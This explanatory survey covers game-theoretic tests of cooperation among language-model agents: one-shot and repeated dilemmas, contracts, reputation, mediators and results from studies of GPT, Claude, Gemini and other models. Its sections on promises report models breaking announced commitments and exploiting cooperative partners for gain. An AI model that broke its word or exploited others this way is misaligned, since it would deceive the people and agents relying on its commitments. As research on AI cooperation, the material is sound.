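# Testing cooperation among language-model agents with repeated games, public goods, reputation, mediation and contracts

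## Social dilemmas and what a single exchange can show

A large language model is a program that continues text, producing a reply to a question or instruction word by word. A language-model agent is a model used for a task that requires actions. A surrounding program describes the situation to the model, reads an action from its reply, carries it out and reports what happened. Developers are building agents for trade, negotiation and shared work, and agents that serve different owners will meet. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes platforms where agents from several providers buy services from one another and share resources, while the platform's designer has little control over the agents' goals. Researchers have agents play games to find out whether they can cooperate under such conditions.

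*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language models, uses a typical format for presenting a game as text. The prompt labels the two actions A0 and A1 so that the model cannot infer the answer from the name of a famous game. It lists the points each player receives for every combination of actions and instructs the model to maximise its own total points. The model replies with a percentage for each action, a program draws an action with those probabilities, and both players receive their points.

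### The prisoner's dilemma

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if everyone cooperates. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates gives up points to help the other, while one who defects gains points at the other's expense. The payoffs below come from CoopEval, with the player's own points first and the partner's second.

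| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a partner who cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. Against a partner who defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defection pays better in both cases, and game theorists therefore call it the dominant action. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested, derived the result in a more general form. If the player cooperates with probability *p* and the partner with probability *q*, the player's expected payoff is

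*p* × 2*q* + (1 − *p*) × (3*q* + (1 − *q*)) = 2*q* + 1 − *p*.

The player controls only *p*, and a higher *p* lowers the player's payoff, so the best choice is *p* = 0. The formula also shows that cooperating lowers the player's payoff by one point, whatever the partner does, and raises the partner's by two.

When both players reason this way, they end up with 1 point each, though they could have earned 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their score from 2 points to 3 by defecting.

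The dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs rather than their size. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) covers four games that use the same values, 5, 3, 1 and 0, in different orders. In one of them, the stag hunt, mutual cooperation pays more than betraying a cooperator, so two players have no reason to defect if each is confident that the other will cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, that confidence does not help, because a player who is sure the partner will cooperate earns more by defecting.

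For the same reason, letting each player send a message before choosing does not solve the dilemma. Messages that bind nobody and leave the payoffs unchanged are called cheap talk. A player who believes the promise "I will cooperate" still expects 3 points from defecting and 2 from cooperating, and a player who doubts it still expects 1 from defecting and 0 from cooperating. The promise also carries little information, because a player who intends to defect benefits from a cooperative partner as much as an honest player does and so has every reason to make the same promise. Tewolde and colleagues therefore leave cheap talk off their list of cooperation mechanisms, which they define as changes to the rules of interaction that make cooperation worthwhile for a self-interested player.

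Even a binding promise from one player to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma leaves the other with an incentive to defect. In some prompts in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic tests of AI safety, the other party has sent a private message about what it intends to do. In others, it has entered a binding legal agreement, with significant penalties, that commits it to the action. In a prisoner's dilemma, such an agreement can make the reader of the prompt certain that the partner will cooperate, but defecting still earns the reader 3 rather than 2 because the penalties apply only to the partner.

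### What models do in a single round

One good reason to play such a game only once is that a partner has no later round in which to return the favour. A cooperative choice therefore indicates the model's disposition, meaning what it does when helping lowers its own payoff and brings nothing back. In repeated play, choices reflect both this disposition and calculation about the future. One-shot games are also easy to control, since a researcher can give many models the same decision a hundred times each.

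Li and Shirado (2025) used them in this way in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. Their title comes from a 2012 experiment by David Rand and colleagues, who found that people who decided quickly were more likely to contribute to a common pool and concluded that reflection can suppress a cooperative impulse. Li and Shirado asked whether something similar holds for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. They compared each of four such models with a model from the same company that does not reason explicitly.

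In their prisoner's dilemma, each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the partner, who receives double. If both give, each ends with 200, and if both keep, each ends with 100. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the keeper with 300. These are the payoffs in the table above multiplied by 100. They also ran a public-goods game, in which contributions are multiplied and shared equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. Four players start with 100 points each, and the pool doubles before the split. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of their own 100 points, yet everyone finishes with 200 if all four contribute and with 100 if none do. The figures are the number of cooperative choices in 100 trials.

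| Models (without / with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public-goods game |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but results varied widely between pairs. Cooperation collapsed in the OpenAI and Google models. DeepSeek V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without explicit reasoning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated almost always with explicit reasoning. Developers also trained the two models in each pair differently, so the table alone is not enough to show that reasoning itself caused the drop.

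A second experiment comes closer to doing so because it holds the model fixed. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o write out a set number of reasoning steps before choosing in the public-goods game. Its cooperation rate was 0.96 with one step, fell by about 60 per cent with five or six, and was 0.33 with fifteen. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 57.7 per cent, although a request to reconsider may suggest that the first answer was wrong.

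How to interpret these numbers depends on the prompts. Li and Shirado described the options but gave the models no objective, adding that everything else, including "preferable strategies, trust level, and future interaction", was uncertain. The models therefore had to supply their own aims, which a test of disposition ought to bring out. In one of the five-step chains, GPT-4o's last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although it had not been told to do so. But a prompt that leaves future interaction open does not quite describe a one-shot game, and some of the cooperation may have been a precaution in case the models met their partners again.

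Tewolde and colleagues removed the uncertainty about aims by telling each model to maximise its own points. They first had six models play each other without any cooperation mechanism in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public-goods game. To average across games, they normalised the payoffs so that players score 0 if all defect and 1 if all cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means subtracting one point from each payoff, so a lone defector scores 2 and the exploited cooperator scores −1.

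The average score was 0.072. The recent models almost always defected, and in most cases did so every time. Only GPT-4o, from May 2024, still cooperated about half the time, though it contributed in only about a fifth of cases in the public-goods game. The other models exploited it, so it scored −0.132, less than it would have if every model had defected. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 0.143. The gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models had also closed. Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off defected like the rest, as did Qwen3-30B, a small model from Alibaba. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on reasoning text, including those that don't reason before answering.

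GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials in Li and Shirado's study and in about half in Tewolde and colleagues' study. The stated objectives differed, but this may not explain the whole difference, because Tewolde and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to think step by step, which by itself lowers its cooperation, and let it answer with probabilities instead of a single choice.

Those odds raise doubt about whether the remaining half was real cooperation. In some replies, GPT-4o correctly identified the dominant action but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Unpredictability has no value when one action is best whatever the other players do, so at least some of this apparent cooperation was a mistake.

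The main weakness of the one-shot test as a test of cooperation is that researchers cannot use it to tell inability to cooperate from sound play. An agent instructed to maximise its own points is right to defect, so a model that could sustain a mutually beneficial partnership for a hundred rounds will give the same answer as one that could not manage two. Human players are a poor comparison here. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) notes that experiments have repeatedly found them cooperating fairly often even in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but they bring their own concerns to the laboratory, and nobody has told them to care only about points. The figure of 0.072 is best read as a baseline. It shows that these models, given such instructions, will not cooperate unless something in the situation makes cooperation earn them more points, but it does not show what they would do in that case.

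### What one round leaves out

Social cohesion here means how well a group of agents keeps cooperating when a member could gain by defecting. A single simultaneous choice cannot show this, because the agents have no earlier cooperation to maintain and no later round in which to respond to a defection. For example, a player who always cooperates and a player who cooperates only until its partner first defects make the same choice in the first round. If the partner defects in every round, the unconditional cooperator is exploited each time, while the other player is exploited only once.

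Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to average scores in general in *SODE*, a framework for studying how agents respond to one another. Very different strategies can produce identical totals, so they look at conduct instead. One of their measures is how much lower a player's cooperation rate is after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. A large drop indicates retaliation, while a drop near zero means the player barely reacts to betrayal, which Jung and colleagues call passive compliance when the player keeps cooperating. Forgiveness requires a longer record, because one player must defect, be punished and return to cooperation before another can forgive.

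People tend to stop cooperating as a known last round approaches, because there is no future cooperation left to protect. A one-shot game has only a last round, so it also cannot show whether an agent would have cooperated in earlier rounds, or for how long.

A single exchange also cannot show how a group copes with a free rider, a player who shares in the common benefit without contributing. Li and Shirado saw some of this when they repeated their public-goods game for ten rounds with two copies of GPT-4o and two of o1. GPT-4o began by cooperating 95 per cent of the time and o1 20 per cent, roughly as their one-shot scores would suggest. GPT-4o then cooperated less, o1 contributed somewhat more, and the group's cooperation rate settled below 50 per cent.

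Promises also need time, but several studies allow only one message before a single choice. In the one-shot condition of *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), agents send a message and then choose. One agent in a prisoner's dilemma points out that mutual cooperation would leave both with a penalty of only 1. The largest test of this type, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), scored nine models on one announcement followed by one action in six games, including a public-goods game. The models broke their announced promises in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, ranging from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

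That figure includes broken promises that left the group no worse off or even helped it, so it is not a rate of defection. When a model could profit at the group's expense, it did so in 38.4 per cent of cases. Shi and colleagues assigned the promises, rather than letting the models make their own, so that every model would face the same situations. This is a sensible control, but it limits the result to whether a commitment on the record affects what a model does when breaking it brings no reaction. They suggest studying repeated interaction next.

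Three months later, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took that step in *When Agents Lie*, letting groups of five agents write their own announcements over ten rounds. After each round, every agent saw what the others had announced, done and earned, and rated how much it trusted them. In the public-goods game, each agent had 5 tokens, and the pool grew by half before it was split. Each agent earned 5.00 if nobody gave anything and 7.50 if everybody gave everything.

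| Groups of five copies | Broken promises, first round | Broken promises, tenth round | Payoff, first round | Payoff, tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 5.12 | 5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 8% | 5.00 | 6.07 |

If the experiment had stopped after one round, it would have recorded two models that nearly always broke their word and contributed almost nothing. By the tenth round, both nearly always kept their word, but the GPT-5.2 agents still gave almost nothing while the Claude Opus 4.6 agents had become moderately generous. The average payoff in this game rises by half a point for every token the average agent gives, so the final payoffs imply contributions of about 0.06 tokens for GPT-5.2 and a little over 2 for Claude. Shi and colleagues caution that the change may come from sensitivity to the prompt rather than strategic learning, but on either explanation, behavior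 in the first round was a poor guide to behavior in the tenth.

### A consequence for defecting

A proper test needs a consequence for defecting, which the one-shot dilemma lacks, but not necessarily many rounds. Extra rounds supply that consequence only if players can see what happened before and respond to it. If agents have no record of the past, ten rounds are ten separate dilemmas, and defection dominates in each.

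Defection can have consequences in a single round too. Suppose both players sign a contract, which the test enforces, that anyone who defects must pay the other player 2 points. A player who defects against a cooperator now keeps only 1 of the 3 points, less than the 2 for cooperating. If the partner defects, cooperating brings 2 points from the payment, while defecting brings 1 because the two payments cancel. Cooperation is now the dominant action, even though the players meet only once. A mediator can achieve something similar by acting for players who delegate their decision to it, under a published rule that it cooperates if both delegate and defects if only one does. A player who refuses and defects against a partner who has delegated gets 1 point, whereas delegating would have brought 2. Neither arrangement requires the agents to care about each other because, as Tewolde puts it, the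 designer changes the interaction and leaves the agents' goals alone.

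## Four ways to make cooperation pay, from research before language models

Economists, political scientists, biologists and computer scientists worked out the main cooperation mechanisms long before anyone could try them on language models. The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section lets us compare them directly. A player who cooperates in that game loses 1 point and gives the partner 2, whatever the partner does. A mechanism works if it makes a defector lose more than the 1 point saved by defecting. The defector loses points through a payment under a contract, and because other players stop cooperating under repetition, reputation and mediation.

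### Contracts

The economist Ronald Coase published the idea behind contracts in 1960, in work on externalities, the costs and benefits that one party's actions bring to others. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, restate his argument: if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties should be able to agree on payments that lead to the best joint outcome. Suppose an action costs one person *y* and is worth a larger amount, *x*, to a neighbour. Any payment between *y* and *x* leaves both better off. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating loses a player 1 point and gains the partner 2, so a payment between 1 and 2 points would make cooperation benefit both.

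One such deal is the contract from the previous section, under which a defector pays the other player 2 points. It changes the payoffs to:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Player defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does. The payment equals the harm a defection does to the partner, so the defector bears that harm instead. A smaller payment, *f*, also makes cooperation better if it is more than 1 point. If the partner cooperates, a player earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − *f* by defecting. If the partner defects, the player earns *f* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. When both players cooperate, neither pays.

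Signing is also in each player's interest. If the partner signs, a player gets 2 points by signing and 1 by refusing, because both players defect without a contract. If the partner refuses, signing has no effect.

The argument requires a third party that can observe the actions and enforce the payments. It also requires that players can transfer what they value. Tewolde and colleagues give the counterexample of an item with sentimental value, which is worth less to whoever receives it.

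It also matters that both players are bound. Suppose only one player, the promiser, can promise payments, and the partner cannot refuse them. The smallest offer that changes the partner's behaviour is slightly more than 1 point for cooperating. The partner then cooperates, but the promiser still gains by defecting and ends up with just under 2 points, while the partner gets just over 1. The promiser could bring about mutual cooperation by also promising to pay the partner if the promiser defects, but would then keep no more than 1 of the 4 points available, because the partner can always take 3 by defecting against a cooperator.

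Jackson and Wilkie (2005) asked whether it helps if both players can make such promises. In their example, two people can each spend 5 points to provide one unit of a shared good. The first unit is worth 4 points to each of them and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gains 2 points, and if neither does, each gets nothing. A lone contributor loses 1 point while the other person gains 4, so this is another prisoner's dilemma.

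Suppose each promises the other 2 points for contributing. Contributing is then never worse than holding back, and both can end up with 2. But the first player does better by promising the second slightly more than 1 point for every unit that either of them contributes. This rewards the second player for contributing and makes the first player lose more points by contributing. The second player then contributes and the first does not, which leaves the first with nearly 3 points and the second with almost nothing. Since either player can do this, the promises that would have supported cooperation are not an equilibrium. Jackson and Wilkie conclude that binding, costless contracts do not guarantee an efficient outcome, because players use their promises to change the game to their own advantage.

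How far this failure extends depends on the payoffs. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005), who studied promised payments in prisoner's dilemmas, cite an earlier proof that players cannot reach the efficient outcome in certain games of this type. With the payoffs in the previous section's table, the same manoeuvre brings a player at most 2 points, the same as mutual cooperation. If it brought slightly more, the failure would occur in that game too.

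A simple remedy is to make a contract take effect only if everyone accepts it. If a player insists on better terms than the other will accept, they play the original game and that player gets 1 point.

### Repetition

Contracts need an enforcer, but players who meet repeatedly can cooperate without one, because each can treat the other according to how the other treated them before. This is called direct reciprocity.

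The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the idea famous with computer tournaments, which he reported in 1980 and discussed at length in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Programs played the prisoner's dilemma against one another over many rounds, and a simple strategy called tit-for-tat did especially well. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod concluded, among other things, that a player should never be the first to defect.

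The mathematics is easiest with a harsher strategy, the grim trigger. A player using it cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability, and that both players use the grim trigger. A player who keeps cooperating expects

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects at once takes 3 points in the first round. Both players defect from then on, so the total is

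3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2.

The same condition follows from counting rounds. A defection gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round, so it brings no net gain if the players expect at least one later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ / (1 − δ), which reaches 1 when δ is 1/2. With δ = 0.8, players expect four later rounds, so cooperating throughout brings 10 points on average and defecting at once brings 7. Waiting to defect later does not help either, because the expected number of later rounds is the same in every round.

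A threat deters only if the player who makes it would carry it out. Players using the grim trigger would carry out the threat, because once both have switched to defection, each expects the other to defect whatever happens, and defecting is the best reply. Game theorists call such a set of strategies a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by departing from it at any point, even one the players never expect to reach.

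Punishment need not be permanent to deter defection. If δ = 0.8 and players return to cooperation after three rounds of mutual defection, a defector gains 1 point but loses an expected 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points. Punishment is milder under tit-for-tat. A player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 1 point and, if there is a next round, receives 0 in it instead of 2. The expected loss is 1.6 points, so the net loss is 0.6 points, compared with 3 under the grim trigger.

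The difference matters when players make mistakes. After a single accidental defection, two players using the grim trigger earn 1 point per round for the rest of the game. Two tit-for-tat players do somewhat better, but they can end up taking turns defecting, each retaliating for the other's last defection. Each gets 3 points in one round and 0 in the next, an average of 1.5, until another mistake breaks the pattern.

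Repetition can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation, and it doesn't ensure that players reach the best one. The folk theorems show, roughly, that if δ is high enough, players can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them more than they would get under punishment. With δ = 0.8, for example, two players could agree to take turns exploiting each other, and each would average about 1.5 points per round. The player being exploited in a given round would accept it, because refusing would leave them with 1 point per round from then on.

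All this depends on players not knowing which round is the last. Suppose they know they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect, whatever has happened before. Their behaviour in round nine then cannot affect round ten, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. A known maximum has the same effect even if play may stop sooner, because players can start this reasoning from the last possible round. Game theorists therefore let chance decide after each round whether the game continues.

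### Reputation

Direct reciprocity fails if partners rarely meet again. A player who defects and moves on to somebody new escapes retaliation, unless the new partner knows what happened. Under indirect reciprocity, players treat a partner according to how that partner treated others.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, asked how much players need to know about each other for this to work. The prisoner's dilemma gives the answer directly if it is treated as two simultaneous gifts, in which each player decides whether to pay 1 point to give the other 2. Suppose that partners change every round and that nearly everyone cooperates unless they know the partner to be a defector. Let *q* be the probability that a player knows the partner's record. A cooperator earns 2 points per round. A habitual defector earns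 1 point from a partner who knows the record and 3 from one who does not, which averages

*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 3 = 3 − 2*q*.

This is less than 2 if *q* is greater than 1/2. More generally, if helping costs *c* and is worth *b*, the defector saves *c* every round and misses out on *b* with probability *q*. Cooperation pays if *bq* > *c*, or

*q* > *c* / *b*.

Reputation can sustain cooperation only if the chance of knowing a partner's record exceeds the ratio of the cost of helping to its benefit. Nowak and Sigmund note that this resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which help between relatives can evolve if their relatedness exceeds the same ratio.

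The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a good reputation brings benefits only in later rounds. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, a player is a potential donor in about half the rounds and a potential recipient in the others. They show that the average number of rounds must also exceed (*bq* + *c*) / (*bq* − *c*). If helping costs the donor 1 and gives the recipient 2, the average must exceed three rounds when every record is known, five when players know three records in four, and eleven when they know three in five.

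Nowak and Sigmund also ran simulations in which each player had an image score that started at 0, rose by one when the player helped and fell by one when the player refused. Each player had a fixed threshold and helped only recipients whose scores met it. Helping reduced the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. The population had 100 players, with about 2.5 interactions each per generation, and players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations, the only remaining strategy was to help anyone with a score of 0 or higher.

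Cooperation was less common in larger groups when players had incomplete information. In another set of simulations, about ten randomly chosen players observed each interaction. Cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100, even though players had the same number of interactions on average. Ten observers are half of a group of 20 but a tenth of a group of 100, so players in the larger groups were much less likely to know a partner's record.

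When the simulations allowed occasional mutations, populations also cycled endlessly between cooperation and defection. Players who helped only those with good scores drove out the defectors. With few defectors left to refuse, players who helped everyone did equally well and spread by chance. Defectors then exploited these players and spread again.

Image scoring makes this worse because a refusal lowers a player's score no matter whom the player refused. A player who meets a known defector can give up 1 point to help and protect their score, or keep the point and lower their score. They face the same choice with a deserving partner. Cooperation is worthwhile only if a good score is worth more than 1 point, but then helping the defector is worthwhile too. The rule therefore discourages the refusals that keep defectors in check.

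The economist Robert Sugden had described a way around the problem in 1986. Under his standing rule, everyone begins in good standing and loses it only by refusing somebody who is in good standing. Theorists call refusing a defector "justified defection" because it doesn't harm the player's standing. Refusing saves a point whoever the partner is, so players have an incentive to refuse defectors, but the threat of losing their standing gives them a reason to cooperate with partners in good standing.

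If all records are complete and public, the calculation for standing is the same as for the grim trigger, except that δ is now the chance that the player will play again with anyone. The same two players need never meet twice. A player who defects against someone in good standing gets 3 points once and then 1 per round, since every later partner defects in response. Cooperation still requires δ to be at least 1/2.

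In *How should we define goodness?* (2004), Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for rules of judgement that keep cooperation stable. The later paper *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* describes the result as eight social norms, the "leading eight", under which cooperation can evolve even when players sometimes make errors. The norms differ on some points, such as whether a good player who helps a bad one keeps a good reputation, but stability requires that justified defection be judged good under all of them. Image scoring is not one of the eight, and other theorists found that cooperation under it is unstable if players sometimes fail to help when they meant to.

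The better rules need more information. An observer using image scoring needs to know only whether a player helped. Under standing, the observer also needs to know whether the player's partner deserved help, which depends on whom that partner had refused earlier, and so on back through the record. Nowak and Sigmund warn that mistakes can spread along this chain. An observer who wrongly believes that a refused partner was in good standing will think badly of the player who refused, and may refuse that player in turn. Anyone who knows that the player did nothing wrong will then think badly of the observer. The analysis behind the leading eight avoids this problem by assuming that everyone always agrees on each player's reputation.

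People may not follow these rules. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, asked people to judge behaviour in everyday scenarios. They rated justified defection as neither good nor bad and tended to withhold judgement. If language models learned to judge fairness from human writing, they may not excuse justified defection either.

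### Delegation mediators

In a 2009 paper, the game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed a third party that can act for players who ask it to. This delegation mediator follows a rule that everyone knows in advance. Players who decline its services remain free to choose any action, and the mediator neither fines nor rewards anyone. Tewolde and colleagues compare it to a navigation system that chooses routes for the drivers who use it while the others find their own way.

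Under the rule from the previous section, the mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone. Each player has three options, and the table lists that player's own points.

| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates without the mediator | Partner defects without the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Player cooperates without the mediator** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
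| **Player defects without the mediator** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating earns more than cooperating independently, whatever the partner does. Compared with defecting independently, it earns one point more if the partner also delegates and the same otherwise. Delegating therefore carries no more risk than defecting. If the partner defects, the mediator defects too, and the player gets 1 point either way.

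Delegating is safe because the mediator cooperates only when both players have delegated. If it cooperated for everyone who delegated, delegating would be no better than cooperating unconditionally, and the partner could defect and take 3 points.

Monderer and Tennenholtz were interested in outcomes where no group of players can gain by deviating together, which is a stricter condition than Nash equilibrium. Mutual delegation meets this condition here. The two players can't both gain by deviating together, because no combination of actions gives both of them more than 2 points.

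In a larger group, the same rule lets one refusal end cooperation for all, because the mediator cooperates only when everybody delegates. The designer can choose a more lenient rule, but any leniency makes it more attractive to stay outside and benefit from the cooperation of others.

Players must also trust the mediator to follow the published rule and to identify who has delegated, because it makes the decision for them. But mediation works in a single round and requires neither transferable points nor a record of past behaviour.

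### Why mutual defection can survive

Tewolde and colleagues prove in a single theorem that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of the four mechanisms, but they point out that universal defection remains one too. In a repeated game, the best reply to a partner who defects in every round regardless is to do the same. A good reputation brings no benefit if everybody ignores reputations. A player gains nothing by delegating if their partner will not delegate, or by signing a contract if their partner will not sign. Some forms of contract can rule out the bad equilibria, but the simple version that needs everyone's consent cannot.

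The mechanisms differ in how confident a player must be in the partner to try cooperating. In the repeated game with δ = 0.8, a player might face a partner who either uses the grim trigger or always defects. Against a partner using the grim trigger, the grim trigger earns 10 points and always defecting earns 7. Against a partner who always defects, the grim trigger earns 4 and always defecting earns 5, because cooperating in the opening round loses a point. The grim trigger is therefore the better choice if the chance that the partner uses it is above one in four.

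Reputation can require a larger share of cooperators than repeated play does. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, players who help only those with a good record must make up more than three quarters of the population, or defectors take over. This figure assumes an average of five rounds, that every record is known, and that helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2. The roles in the model differ from those in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the two thresholds are not strictly comparable. But the higher figure reflects the fact that a reputation is valuable only if many other people act on it.

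With a well-designed mediator or contract, an agent has reason to join if there is any chance that its partner will too, because delegating or signing alone leaves it no worse off. The difficulty comes earlier, when someone has to design and propose a rule that works and the others have to recognise that it does.

These calculations show that self-interested players can cooperate, but not that they will. Even if two players both understand the argument for the grim trigger, each is right to defect from the first round if they think the other has only a one-in-ten chance of cooperating.

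## Repeated games with language models, 2023 to 2026

Patient players can cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because defecting now loses them points later. A language model may cooperate without weighing those payoffs. Researchers have written about tit-for-tat and the grim trigger for more than forty years, and a model trained on their work could simply reproduce either strategy. Experimenters can distinguish the two explanations by changing the incentives. A model that responds to incentives will cooperate less when the game is likely to end soon or when cooperating means giving up more points, while a model that is reciting a strategy will make the same moves as before.

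### How a repeated test is set up

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models with a typical prompt, which resembles the prompt for a one-shot game but also lists both players' moves in earlier rounds. A program adds each new round to the list.

The experimenter has to decide what to tell players about the length of the game. Affonso announces ten rounds, which gives a self-interested player a reason to defect at the end. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), the game lasts thirty rounds, but the prompt mentions only a good chance of another round. This hides the last round but leaves unclear how much future rounds should count. Stating the exact chance that the game will end after each round avoids both problems and allows a comparison with theory.

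Most of the experiments below use the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments: 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. A player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 points immediately but can get 2 fewer in every later round, so the grim trigger again requires a continuation probability of at least 1/2 to sustain cooperation.

Many prompts, like those in CoopEval, give the actions neutral names. Affonso draws a random pair of letters for each match, such as J and F or Q and X. Neutral names make it harder for a model to recite a memorised answer, but it may still do so if it recognises the game from its payoffs.

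Results also depend on the opponent. Two copies of a model that both open with cooperation may never face a defection, so a perfect score in self-play doesn't show how they would respond to one. Copies may also cooperate because each predicts that the other will make the same choice. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found that this prediction, rather than the partner's identity, explained the cooperation between copies. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices seemed likely to match their own as they did with a copy. In cross-play, where different models play each other, each model's score depends on which others take part. A program that follows a fixed strategy gives every model the same opponent, and researchers can work out the best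 reply to it.

### Reading a strategy from the moves

The cooperation rate is the share of a player's choices that are cooperative. A rate of 50 per cent could come from a player who alternates or from one who stops cooperating halfway through. Researchers therefore also calculate how often a player cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The table shows what four well-known strategies do after each outcome, with C for cooperate and D for defect. All four cooperate in the first round.

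| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C |
| Forgiver | C | D | C | C |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 points and changes it after earning 1 or 0. Forgiver defects only if its partner has just exploited it. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates when tit-for-tat would retaliate.

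In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) derive three measures of character from such records. Niceness is how often a player cooperates in the first round, though other researchers use the word for never defecting first. Retaliation is the share of a partner's defections that the player answers with a defection, and forgivingness is the share that it answers with cooperation. These two shares always add up to 100 per cent, so a player that always cooperates whatever its partner does counts as perfectly forgiving.

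### The first experiments

Akata, Schulz and colleagues released *Playing repeated games with large language models* in 2023 and published it in 2025. They had models play games of a fixed length against each other, against human-like strategies and against people. The models did well in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, which reward self-interest, and less well in games that required coordination. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* singles out GPT-4 as especially unforgiving. After its partner defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, even if the partner went back to cooperating.

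That looks like the grim trigger, but it also fits self-interest. If a partner cooperates whatever happens, defecting earns 5 points per round and cooperating earns 3.

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) found signs that GPT-4 responded to both the payoffs and the cover story. GPT-4 defected less as cooperation became more rewarding. It also cooperated more when the cover story was about friends sharing than when the same game had a different story.

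*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) extended play to 100 rounds. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 faced opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability that differed between conditions. All three models cooperated at least as much as people typically do and rarely defected first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the opponent defected only occasionally, while Llama 3 played more strategically.

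A random opponent shows clearly how a model reacts to defection. It is less useful for testing the incentive to cooperate, because the opponent's moves do not depend on what the model does, so defecting in every round earns the most however long the game lasts.

### Tournaments and written strategies in 2025

Singh and colleagues entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds, which both players knew in advance, or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round. The models did at least as well as the best classical strategies, including tit-for-tat. But the prompt named the iterated prisoner's dilemma and asked the model to "cooperate or defect", so a model that had only memorised good strategies would also have done well. The paper does not compare cooperation under the two kinds of ending, which would have tested whether the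 models respond to the incentive.

In a second experiment, the opponent changed strategy during the match. In the results table, the models took an average of 3.7 rounds to recover and people took 5.4, yet the paper concludes elsewhere that people adapt faster. Only ten people took part, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

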